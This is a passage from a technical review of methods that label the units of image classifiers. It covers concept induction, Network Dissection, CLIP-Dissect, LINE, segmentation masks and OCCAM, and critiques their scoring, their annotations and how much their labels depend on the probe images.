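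*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests how faulty labels affect different scores. A good score should fall when a concept loses some of its correct labels or gains wrong ones. The table shows how often each score fell for two layers of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Accuracy here is the same measure as coverage, and recall is the share of activating images that have the label.

| Score | Labels missing, final layer | Labels missing, earlier layer | Extra labels, final layer | Extra labels, earlier layer |
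|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| recall | 95.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| F1 | 56.8% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| correlation | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Accuracy never fell when labels were missing, as the car example would lead us to expect. This matters for concept induction because ECII ranks its descriptions by coverage alone. Correlation did well on both tests, so it is probably a better choice when some tags are missing.

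### Causes that nobody annotated

A search can return only names that appear in the tags or the ontology. In their agricultural study, Dalal and colleagues mention a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark from the photographs' source. If the tags for those photographs include "horse" but not "watermark", the description "contains some horse" fits the photographs perfectly but misses what the classifier used. Dalal and colleagues also mention a model that used only eight background pixels from each plant photograph and was right 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. No object tag could explain that accuracy.

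ADE20K's object tags do not describe texture or viewpoint either. If a unit responds to rough surfaces, or to scenes photographed from above, the search has to name it after an object that tends to appear in such photographs.

Dalal and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap by giving DL-Learner computed properties of image patches, such as edge and texture measures, instead of object tags. They tested 48,013 pairs of a unit and a property on new images and confirmed 27.4% of them. The average was 40.2% for layers in the middle of the networks but only 12.0% for deep layers. These descriptions therefore seem least useful in deep layers, where object names work best. They are also harder to understand than object names, since most people don't know what a high value on a texture measure looks like.

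Masks have the same limitation. La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label. The best available explanation was "trade name", with an overlap of 0.093. When they added the missing names and had a model draw the masks, the explanation included the new names and the overlap increased, but someone first had to look at the images and notice what was missing.

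Even when a name is available, the network may not use the thing it refers to. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well a classifier can recognise the concepts in Broden and the scenes that researchers explain with them. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others and adjusts for how common they are. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, with these five objects:

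| Object | Normalised average precision |
|---|---|
| toilet | 39.9% |
| shower | 18.8% |
| countertop | 12.6% |
| bathtub | 11.1% |
| screen door | 9.6% |

If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it probably does not identify a bathroom by first finding the bathtub. But the comparison favours scenes, because their scores come from a network trained specifically to recognise them, whereas the concept scores come from simple linear classifiers that use another network's features. Some of these classifiers had little more than ten positive examples, so a shortage of annotations may explain part of the gap.

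### Cats in cartons

When two objects often appear together in images, it is hard to tell which one a unit responds to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons but receives the label "cat" because cats often sit in them. To avoid such errors, the paper proposes also using images that resemble the activating ones but leave the unit inactive. For example, a photograph of a cat on a sofa would count against "cat".

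Concept induction already uses negative examples, but researchers pick them only for their low activation. If most of the negatives show streets and kitchens, few will contain a cat or a carton, and the two descriptions will have nearly the same coverage.

La Rosa and Gilpin's results give some idea of how common the problem is. They explained the same units twice, once with ADE20K's human-made masks and once with masks from a model. For the strongest activations, the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their labels. They sorted the mismatched labels into groups, with these shares of all concepts:

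| Relation between the mismatched labels | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| a more general WordNet term covers both | 4% |
| appear together in over 75% of the activating images | 8% |
| appear together in over 50% | 17% |
| appear together less often or never | 19% |

For about a quarter of the concepts, the explanations named different things that usually appear together. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, such as "mountain" and "hill". Others are different objects, such as a traffic light and a road, which masks ought to separate. But the average overlap for the strongest activations is only about 0.07, so a small difference between two sets of masks may change which label is chosen.

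### Two million classes and the words in the tags

Dalal and colleagues consider the size of their background knowledge a major advantage. They compare its two million classes with the 20,000 common English words that CLIP-Dissect, a method based on a vision-language model, uses as candidate labels. However, a class can appear in an explanation only if its name exactly matches an image tag or if it lies above a class whose name does. ADE20K's dictionary had 3,169 names, and the tags on the 1,370 probe images probably include only some of them.

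If the hierarchy contributed to the explanations, some confirmed labels should be more general than the tags. The 20 confirmed labels use 28 different names, and nearly all refer to specific things an annotator would outline, such as "soap_dish", "footboard" and "central_reservation". None resembles a typical Wikipedia category like "American inventors". The most general names are "building" and "edifice". "Building" is an ADE20K tag, and "edifice" could be a synonym from the annotations rather than a class higher in the hierarchy.

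ECII's default settings may be partly responsible, because they delete classes that appear in both the positive and negative examples, and a general class such as "structure" nearly always appears in both.

This would be easy to test by running the search again with the tags alone. If the 20 labels stayed the same, the two million classes would have made no difference to them. Until someone runs this test, the experiments offer little evidence that a large hierarchy improves the labels.

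### The same network with different photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the probe images. They explained a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 scenes, first with 19,733 images from ADE20K and then with 10,103 from Pascal, another dataset in Broden. The two datasets show quite different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20K's show the whole room.

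They applied Network Dissection to 123 units with both datasets. About half of the units received very different labels from the two datasets (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the full list in the appendix).

| Unit | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
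| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two units as having similar labels. A unit could respond to both a chair and a horse, but only 7 of the 69 units with very different labels passed the 0.04 cut-off for both labels. Perhaps some units respond to a feature that neither dataset has a label for, such as the four legs that chairs and horses share, but this is only a guess.

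The explanations of predictions also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression to predict the network's answers from the object labels. The most important objects for an ice hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when the labels came from ADE20K, but were a plaything and a road when they came from Pascal.

They also trained linear classifiers, much like the simplest mapping networks, to detect 32 common concepts from the network's activations. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, but their weights differed greatly between the two, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Comparing classifiers trained on two halves of ADE20K would have been a useful control, because many different sets of weights can detect the same concept, so some of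 the disagreement may not be due to the dataset.

Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well probe images could account for the network at all. They kept the network's features and retrained only its last layer to reproduce the original predictions on each dataset. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. A description based on object labels contains much less information than the features, so we should expect it to match fewer predictions.

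La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K to probe a network that identifies bird species. Among the best matches for the strongest activations were "pool table", with an overlap of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Both scores are far above the average of 0.052, though neither concept is relevant to the bird photographs the network learned from. In a study, 100 participants rated the explanations based on ADE20K 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared with 4.30 for explanations that could use bird species, colours and body parts.

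Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probe images similar to the training images. Most of the concept induction experiments meet this condition, since they use ADE20K for both training and probing. The resulting labels may still not apply to photographs from other sources.

Chance also affects which images end up in a probe set. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this effect by drawing 100 random samples, with replacement, from one set of probe images and relabelling the units of a ResNet-50 with each sample. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, possibly because masks provide information about location. But since all 100 samples came from the same collection, a label that stayed the same across them could still change if the probe set were switched from ADE20K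 to Pascal.

Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of likely labels for each unit instead of a single label. They add the most frequent labels until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 samples, and they derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. This guarantee holds only if the right concept is among the candidates, so it does not help with causes that nobody annotated.

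Their simulations also show that some scores need many more images for rare concepts. This is a practical concern for concept induction, because Dalal and colleagues' 1,370 probe images would include only one or two examples of an object that appears in one photograph in a thousand.

### Units that respond when something is absent

So far, the explanations have mostly named things that are present in a photograph. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study units that respond more strongly when something is absent. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept in an image if adding the concept would lower the unit's activation.

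A network can do this with a negative weight. Suppose that one unit detects an Irish setter's coat, another detects a spaniel's snout, and a third computes

max(0, coat − 2 × snout)

If the coat unit has an activation of 3 and the snout unit is at 0, the third unit's activation is 3. It falls to 1 if the snout unit rises to 1, and to 0 if the snout unit rises to 2. The third unit therefore responds to a setter's coat without a spaniel's snout. Hesse and colleagues find that image classifiers use the absence of features, and that this is especially useful for telling apart similar classes, such as Irish setters and Sussex spaniels.

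Concept induction would probably miss what suppresses the third unit. The images that activate the unit most strongly show setters, so the search might return "contains some setter". The snout appears only in images with low activation, but so do kitchens, streets and everything else that has no effect on the unit. Because the network sets negative values to zero, the activations do not distinguish these images from images of a spaniel that suppresses the unit. A researcher would need to record the values before this step and examine the images with the lowest ones. Hesse and colleagues do something similar by generating images that push a unit's value as low as possible.

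In a compositional formula, "not blue" means that leaving out the blue pixels improves the formula's match with the region where the unit is active in the probe images. Hesse and colleagues point out that this does not show that blue suppresses the unit. To show suppression, a researcher has to add blue to an image and check whether the unit's activation falls.

Tags are even less suited to finding absences, because under the closed-world reading any floor that the annotator forgot to tag counts as absent. An explanation based on the absence of an object therefore needs more complete annotations than one based on the presence of an object.

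The definition is rather broad, because it applies to one image at a time. A unit might encode the absence of a snout in one photograph and be unaffected by a snout in the next. Before describing a unit as an absence detector, a researcher should check that the effect holds across many images.

### Annotations that a specialist can correct

Hand-made annotations have the advantage that people can check and correct them. Someone who doubts the description of the markets can look through the warehouse photographs, tag the man on the forklift and run the search again. If a vision-language model had produced the label, it would be much harder to find out why. Dalal and colleagues note in their agricultural study that such labels inherit the model's lack of transparency.

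Correcting tags need not cost much either. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, workers took roughly 8 seconds per image for the basic task and about 1.2 seconds more for each additional concept. At that speed, one person could check 1,370 images for one new concept in under three and a half hours. Having five people each check all the images would cost about $130 at the ADE20K workers' wage of $7.50 an hour. Adding masks for the concept would take longer per image, but only the images that show it would need them.

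A specialist can also choose a vocabulary that suits the task. For medical images, Dalal and colleagues suggest terms such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), which a list of common English words may lack. Their experiments do not test this, since the labels they confirmed are for everyday things like pillows and roads. Medical labels would also cost more, because an ordinary crowd worker cannot recognise a pleural effusion, so the specialist would have to tag the images as well as choose the terms.

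The façades that art experts annotated for X-NeSyL show that this is possible, at least with a small vocabulary.

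## Doing without hand-made annotations

Several recent methods use trained models to name or outline objects, and one study replaces object names with numbers that a program computes from the pixels. This saves most of the labour, but the explanation then depends on a second system that can also make mistakes.

### Matching activations to words

CLIP is a neural network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the web. It turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and the two lists are similar when the text fits the picture. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to label the units of another network in three steps:

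1. Run the network on a set of images and record the unit's activation for each one.
2. Use CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image.
3. Choose the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

The third step uses weighted pointwise mutual information, which gives higher scores to words that fit the strongly activating images better than they fit images in general. Suppose a unit responds strongly to street photographs and weakly to forest photographs. "Outdoors" fits both, so CLIP-Dissect should score "street" higher.

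Nobody has to tag the images. CLIP takes the annotator's place, and its knowledge of words comes from the people who wrote the captions.

### Eight, twenty or twenty-seven units

In their 2024 study, Dalal and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect with ECII and GPT-4 on the network they had trained to recognise ten scenes. GPT-4 still depended on hand-made annotations, because its input included the images' object tags. They tested all the labels on web images, with the same 80% condition for confirming a label.

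| | CLIP-Dissect | ECII | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs object tags | no | yes | yes |
| Units with a confirmed label | 8 | 20 | 27 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| Units that also passed the statistical test | 8 | 19 | 25 |

GPT-4 does better than ECII if we count units, but worse if we count distinct labels. Dalal and colleagues prefer to count distinct labels because a repeated label may add no new insight. But two units can respond to the same thing, and a method is then right to give them the same label. Counting distinct labels rewards a method for describing similar units in different words.

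The second count also depends on which labels are treated as distinct. GPT-4's 14 labels include "Street Scene" and "Urban Street Scene", "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene", and "Bathroom" and "Bathroom Interior". Merging each pair would leave 11 labels.

The paper reports that 19 distinct labels also passed the statistical test for ECII, 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 12 for GPT-4. In its tables, the gap between ECII and GPT-4 is smaller, at 18 to 14. Two of ECII's 19 successful units share the label "skyscraper", which leaves 18 distinct labels. GPT-4's two failures were "Living Room" for unit 14 and "Urban Street Scene" for unit 31, but both labels succeeded for other units, so all 14 of its distinct labels still count. Unit 31 may also have passed, because its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.0164, and the printed value of 0.164 is probably a misprint.

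CLIP-Dissect's result is surprisingly poor. For 31 of the 48 units in its table, images of the concept named by the label activated the unit less often than other images did. Even with random labels, this should happen for only about half of the units. It happened for 11 of 50 units with ECII and 4 of 50 with GPT-4.

Here are some examples, with the target rate followed by the non-target rate:

| Unit | CLIP-Dissect | ECII | GPT-4 |
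|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restaurants (32%, 34%) | cross_walk (89%, 29%) | Street Scene (92%, 30%) |
| 18 | dining (93%, 74%) | slope (92%, 70%) | Outdoor Scenery (92%, 74%) |
| 38 | bathroom (91%, 33%) | letter_box, go_cart (28%, 31%) | Living Room (95%, 56%) |
| 41 | bedroom (65%, 34%) | open_fireplace, coffee_table (89%, 16%) | Living Room (95%, 42%) |
| 49 | bedroom (96%, 56%) | footboard, chain (89%, 67%) | Bedroom (96%, 36%) |
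| 51 | bedroom (4%, 52%) | road, car (99%, 49%) | Street Scene (98%, 44%) |

Unit 51 responds to nearly all images of roads and streets, but CLIP-Dissect labelled it "bedroom". A mistake in the experiment, such as listing the units or images in the wrong order, might explain errors like this. The published table does contain inconsistencies: for instance, it lists a target rate of 14.063% on 153 images for unit 11, but no whole number of images out of 153 gives that percentage. In tests on other networks, described below, CLIP-Dissect's labels do far better than chance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against CLIP-Dissect in general.

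### Why "bathroom" is easy to confirm

Seven of CLIP-Dissect's eight confirmed units and 22 of GPT-4's 27 have labels that name one of the network's ten scenes, if we count "dining" and "highways" as scene names. With ECII, only the three "skyscraper" labels name a scene.

One reason is that GPT-4 was prompted for "classes of objects or general scenario", so "Bathroom" was an acceptable answer. ECII could use only the object tags and the classes above them in the hierarchy.

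The web test then favours the broader label. The network computes its score for "bathroom" from the 64 units in this layer, so training encourages some of them to respond to bathrooms. A photograph of a bathroom also shows many things. If a unit responded only to mirrors, and 85% of bathroom photographs showed a mirror, the label "bathroom" would meet the 80% condition even though the unit does not respond to bathrooms themselves. But a search for "soap dish" may return close-ups of products on a white background, which look quite unlike the photographs the network learned from.

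Units 18 and 38 show how little a confirmed label can mean. Unit 18 has three confirmed labels, "dining", "slope" and "Outdoor Scenery", all of which passed the statistical test. But it also responds to about 70% or more of the other images, so almost any label might succeed. Unit 38 has the confirmed labels "bathroom" and "Living Room", so perhaps it responds to something the two rooms share.

A stricter test would also require a low non-target rate, but these rates are not comparable between methods. CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 both labelled unit 49 "bedroom", and 96% of bedroom images activated it in both tests. Its non-target rate was 56% in one test and 36% in the other, because each method's non-target images come from searches for that method's other labels. A fair comparison would test every method's labels against the same non-target images.

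Broad labels may still suit readers, who preferred GPT-4's concepts to ECII's in the study that Dalal and colleagues cite.

### Testing the whole layer

Dalal and colleagues also tested whether the layer as a whole represents each concept. They collected web images with and without the concept, recorded the activations of all 64 units, and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the two groups. They measured its accuracy on held-out images. The method resembles the way de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained mapping networks using images of trains.

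| Source of the concepts | Concepts | Mean accuracy, linear boundary | Mean accuracy, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| ECII | 69 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 0.876 | 0.889 |

CLIP-Dissect and ECII perform almost equally well with a linear boundary. Many of the test sets seem to have had fewer than 100 images, so a single image could change a concept's accuracy by more than one percentage point.

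The researchers point out that ECII's mean rises to 0.960 if they keep only its 22 most accurate concepts, the same number of concepts as CLIP-Dissect has. But they chose these 22 after seeing the results. Picking the best third of any list raises its average, so the figure does not show that ECII's concepts are better.

This test also provides little evidence about the labels of individual units. "Fire hydrant" reached 92.5% accuracy with a linear boundary, although only 5.7% of fire hydrant images activated the unit with that label. The classifier can combine all 64 units, and it may succeed by using those that respond to streets. High accuracy means that the layer contains information related to fire hydrants, but ECII could still have assigned the label to the wrong unit.

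### Drawing pictures to test a label

CLIP-Dissect has to choose from a fixed list of words. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a language model to suggest new labels and an image generator to test them. LINE works on one unit at a time and needs only its activations:

1. Start with ten labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five are those that activate the unit most, and five are random.
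2. Give the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the labels with their scores and ask for a new one.
3. Generate five pictures of the new label and record the unit's average activation as its score.
4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times, then ask for a more general label that summarises the best three and score it as well.
5. Return the label with the highest score.

For one unit, the early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model then suggested labels related to exercise, and "weightlifting" became the final label. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

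LINE still depends partly on annotators, because people assigned the ImageNet labels that make up its initial vocabulary. On average, 75% of the final labels came from this vocabulary and 25% from the language model.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD on six combinations of network and training data, using 100 units from each. INVERT uses labelled images, while DnD describes cropped parts of the images that activate a unit.

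The first test compares the unit's activations on newly generated pictures of each label with its activations on control images. The score is the probability that a random picture of the label produces a higher activation than a random control image, so 0.5 is chance.

The second test uses images from a dataset instead of generated pictures. SigLIP, another image-and-text model, scores how well the label fits each image. The researchers then calculate the correlation between these scores and the unit's activations.

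| | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Correlation, all six networks | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Correlation, four convolutional networks | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.058 |

The last row, calculated from their results, leaves out two vision transformers, a different type of network, because a bug in DnD's code affected its labels for them. Without those two networks, LINE no longer leads DnD on correlation, but it is still far ahead on generated pictures.

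This is probably because LINE chooses whichever label produces the most activating pictures, and the first test measures almost the same thing. LINE and the test also used the same image generator, SDXL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its score on the first test fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlation hardly changed.

The average correlation of about 0.05 in the correlation test is too low to support the claim that LINE's labels fit the full range of a unit's activations. It suggests that the labels explain very little of how the units respond to ordinary images, even if they describe the strongest responses well.

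In LINE, a language model and an image generator replace the annotator, and both can fail. The language model may never suggest the right label, especially when the initial labels are unrelated to it. The generator may be unable to draw the label, as happened with "weighted axis", and then the unit's low activation doesn't show whether it responds to the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect this to be a problem for medical and satellite images.

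The second kind of failure is easy to detect, because LINE stores every label with its pictures and scores. Someone can check whether the pictures stored with the label "barometer" show a barometer, then test the label on real photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs. In their examples, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to almost zero. In other cases, the editing model left the object in place or added visible flaws, making the result hard to interpret.

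### Masks from a segmentation model

For compositional formulas, the expensive annotations are the masks. La Rosa and Gilpin have an open-vocabulary segmentation model draw them. Such a model accepts any list of words and marks the matching regions, even for words it did not encounter in training. Their method has three steps:

1. The user writes one or more lists of concepts, such as one for objects and another for colours.
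2. For each list, the segmentation model, CAT-Seg, assigns every pixel the most likely concept.
3. The usual compositional search looks for the formula whose masks best overlap with the unit's region.

Separate lists are necessary because a pixel can receive only one name from each. If "bird" and "wing" were on the same list, a pixel on a bird's wing could not receive both names. Putting them on different lists allows the search to find the combination "bird and wing".

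On ADE20K, the formulas from the model's masks fitted about as well as those from human masks. For the strongest activations, the average overlap was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. For the weakest, it was 0.212 and 0.219, respectively.

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that replacing human masks did not noticeably reduce the quality of the explanations. But each score compares a unit with a different set of masks, so the higher score may not belong to the more accurate formula. If the segmentation model and the explained network both label a tank as an arcade machine, their shared error increases the overlap. Finding the formulas with the model's masks and then scoring them against the human ones would be more informative.

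The method is more useful where no human masks are available. La Rosa and Gilpin used the network that recognises bird species to compare it with human masks for ADE20K photographs and with a segmentation model limited to a fixed list of concepts. The figures are for the strongest activations, and the last two columns are participants' average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Source of the masks | Overlap | Share of the unit's region inside the masks | Alignment rating | Relevance rating |
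|---|---|---|---|---|
| people, on ADE20K photographs | 0.052 | 0.144 | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| model with a fixed list | 0.029 | 0.674 | 3.83 | 2.59 |
| model with the user's lists | 0.077 | 0.188 | 3.32 | 4.30 |

The model with the fixed list produced explanations such as "bird" and "animal". These covered two thirds of the region where the unit was active, and participants gave them the highest rating for alignment, which measures whether the concepts appear in the activated parts of the images. "Bird" is correct for nearly every photograph in this dataset, so it scores well for much the same reason as "bathroom". It does not help distinguish one species from another, so its relevance rating was lower.

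The segmentation model's mistakes carry over into the explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin found that it often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Such errors could arise because the model must give every pixel a name from the list, even when the list lacks the right one.

Users can correct the lists after looking at a unit's activations. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that a bad suggestion does no harm, since the search will not select a concept that fits poorly. This is true of a concept that fits worse than the existing ones, but a new concept also takes pixels away from others on the same list, which can change their scores. A user who adds concepts until one fits may also find a coincidental match, so the final formula should be tested on photographs the user has not seen.

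A researcher can spot wrong masks by drawing the masks over the photographs, or by comparing them with hand-drawn outlines of the relevant objects in a small sample. The researcher could also run two segmentation models and check the photographs where their masks differ, although this would miss errors that both models make.

### Removing objects and recording the effect

The methods so far look for matches between activations and concepts. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a concept from the photograph and measures how the network's output changes. It needs no access to the network's units, so it also works on a commercial classifier that returns only its scores.

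For each photograph, a language model that accepts images suggests concepts, such as "beak" and "feathers" for a macaw. SAM3, a segmentation model, finds their pixels, and a third model, LaMa, fills the area with plausible background. If f(x) is the network's confidence in its original answer for photograph x, and x′ is the edited photograph, the concept's contribution is

s = f(x) − f(x′)

With a confidence of 0.90 before and 0.85 after removing the beak, the beak contributes 0.05.

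Russo and colleagues store the results for all photographs in a graph that links classes, images and concepts to the measured contributions. They call this graph an ontology, but most of it consists of facts about individual photographs, so it is closer to a knowledge base in the sense used here. OCCAM builds this ontology from the network's behaviour instead of taking one as input, as concept induction does.

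A user can then query the graph, for example to find the concepts that contribute most to "macaw" on average. In the published example, these include "parrot", "avian", "tropical_bird" and "macaw", while "beak" and "eye" contribute very little. From these results, a language model generates the conclusion that the classifier relies more on high-level categories than on the beak or eyes.

The size of the masks may explain the result equally well. The masks for "parrot", "avian" and "macaw" probably all cover the whole bird. After editing, the photograph no longer shows a macaw, so any good classifier should become less confident. OCCAM records the size of each mask, and Russo and colleagues adjust for it when they compare several image-and-text models, but the macaw report does not seem to adjust for it.

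The same concern applies to their main comparison. Removing the most influential concept from a photograph reduced a ResNet-50's confidence by 93.9% on average, compared with 84.1% for concepts from CE-FAM, a method that uses the network's internal activations. Removing the main object would cause very large drops whether or not the explanation revealed anything new.

Concepts that are not part of a class can also influence the models. For "volleyball", hair had a large influence on all the image-and-text models in the comparison, and smiling faces influenced two of them. These results suggest that the models use the players as evidence.

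Three models replace the annotator, and an error in any of them can affect the measured contribution. To check the last model, which edits the photographs, Russo and colleagues compared the edited photographs with the originals using the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much two collections of images differ. Because the distances were small (0.76 and 1.20), they conclude that confidence falls because the concept was removed, not because the editing was flawed. But a small difference between whole collections can hide obvious flaws in individual photographs. A better control would be to remove an equally large piece of background from the same photograph. If confidence falls just as much, the concept may not matter.

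They also run a logical reasoner on the graph. It can detect, for example, that someone has linked a contribution to a class instead of an image, but not that a mask for "beak" covers a branch. Only a person looking at the picture, or another segmentation model, could find that error. The graph makes such checks fairly easy because it stores the masks and edited photographs alongside the numbers.

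### Measurements in place of names

A formula can replace the annotator without the need for another neural network. Dalal and colleagues wanted to explain how networks classify plant photographs from small patches that contain little or none of the plant. For one dataset of crops and weeds, such patches alone gave an average accuracy of 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. Object tags are useless for a 20-by-20-pixel patch that may show only soil.

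The researchers used a program called UDAT to calculate 338 numbers for each patch. These fall into 13 families, including:

- edge statistics, which describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes
- Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a certain width and direction
- Tamura measures, which describe how coarse, contrasting and directional a texture looks.

They divided the range of each number into five equal intervals and made each interval a class in an ontology. If the third Gabor value of patch1 is 0.1225, it belongs to the class for values from 0.105 to 0.150. DL-Learner then searched for descriptions that separate patches with high activation from those with low activation, as it did for the warehouses.

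Dalal and colleagues analysed four kinds of network on five datasets, with patches from five positions and units from three depths. They tested each description on held-out patches and accepted it if the unit responded more strongly to matching patches at p < 0.05 and the difference was reasonably large, with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random matching patch activates the unit more than a random non-matching one, minus the probability of the reverse. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.33 means that the matching patch activates the unit more about two thirds of the time.

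The study began with 105,000 combinations of a unit and a family of measures, and DL-Learner found a description for 77,027 of them. Only 48,013 were suitable for the test, and 27.4% of those passed, which is 12.5% of all combinations.

The decline from 40.2% in middle layers to 12.0% in the deepest, with 26.9% in between, seems to show that texture and edges matter most in the middle of a network. But the researchers did not test the same measures everywhere:

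| Family | Middle | Deeper | Deepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge statistics | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gabor filters | 60.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura measures | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier measures | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| object statistics | not tested | not tested | 8.5% |

The two most successful families appear only in the middle layers, which raises the average there. The decline remains for the Tamura and Chebyshev–Fourier measures (the latter describe how finely patterned a patch is), but the averages make it look larger than it is.

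A language model, Claude Sonnet, chose which families to test at each depth, based on its predictions of what the layers represent. Its choices are another possible source of model error in a study that otherwise relies on exact formulas. Researchers could detect such errors by testing the combinations of family and depth that Claude ruled out. Claude also limited the colour histograms to early layers, which the study did not include, so the study has no results on whether the units respond to colour.

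The measurements are easy to check, because anyone with the patch and the formula will get the same number. The division into intervals is more questionable. It uses the smallest and largest values in the dataset, so one unusual patch can stretch the range and push nearly all the others into the same interval.

A user might read that a unit responds to patches whose third Gabor value lies between 0.105 and 0.150. Even an expert in image processing could tell only that the value relates to stripes of a certain width and direction, not whether the stripes come from leaves, soil or the camera.

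The share of successful descriptions also does not measure how much a network depends on the background. Sugarcane had the highest share, at 40.5%, although its networks could classify patches only moderately better than chance. Cassava had the lowest share, at 19.2%, even though its networks beat chance by a larger margin on patches.

The explanation is more useful as a starting point for an experiment. For example, a researcher could blur the stripes in a set of photographs, leave the plants unchanged and see whether the network's answers change. Dalal and colleagues propose such experiments as future work because the associations they found do not establish which measures influence the classification.
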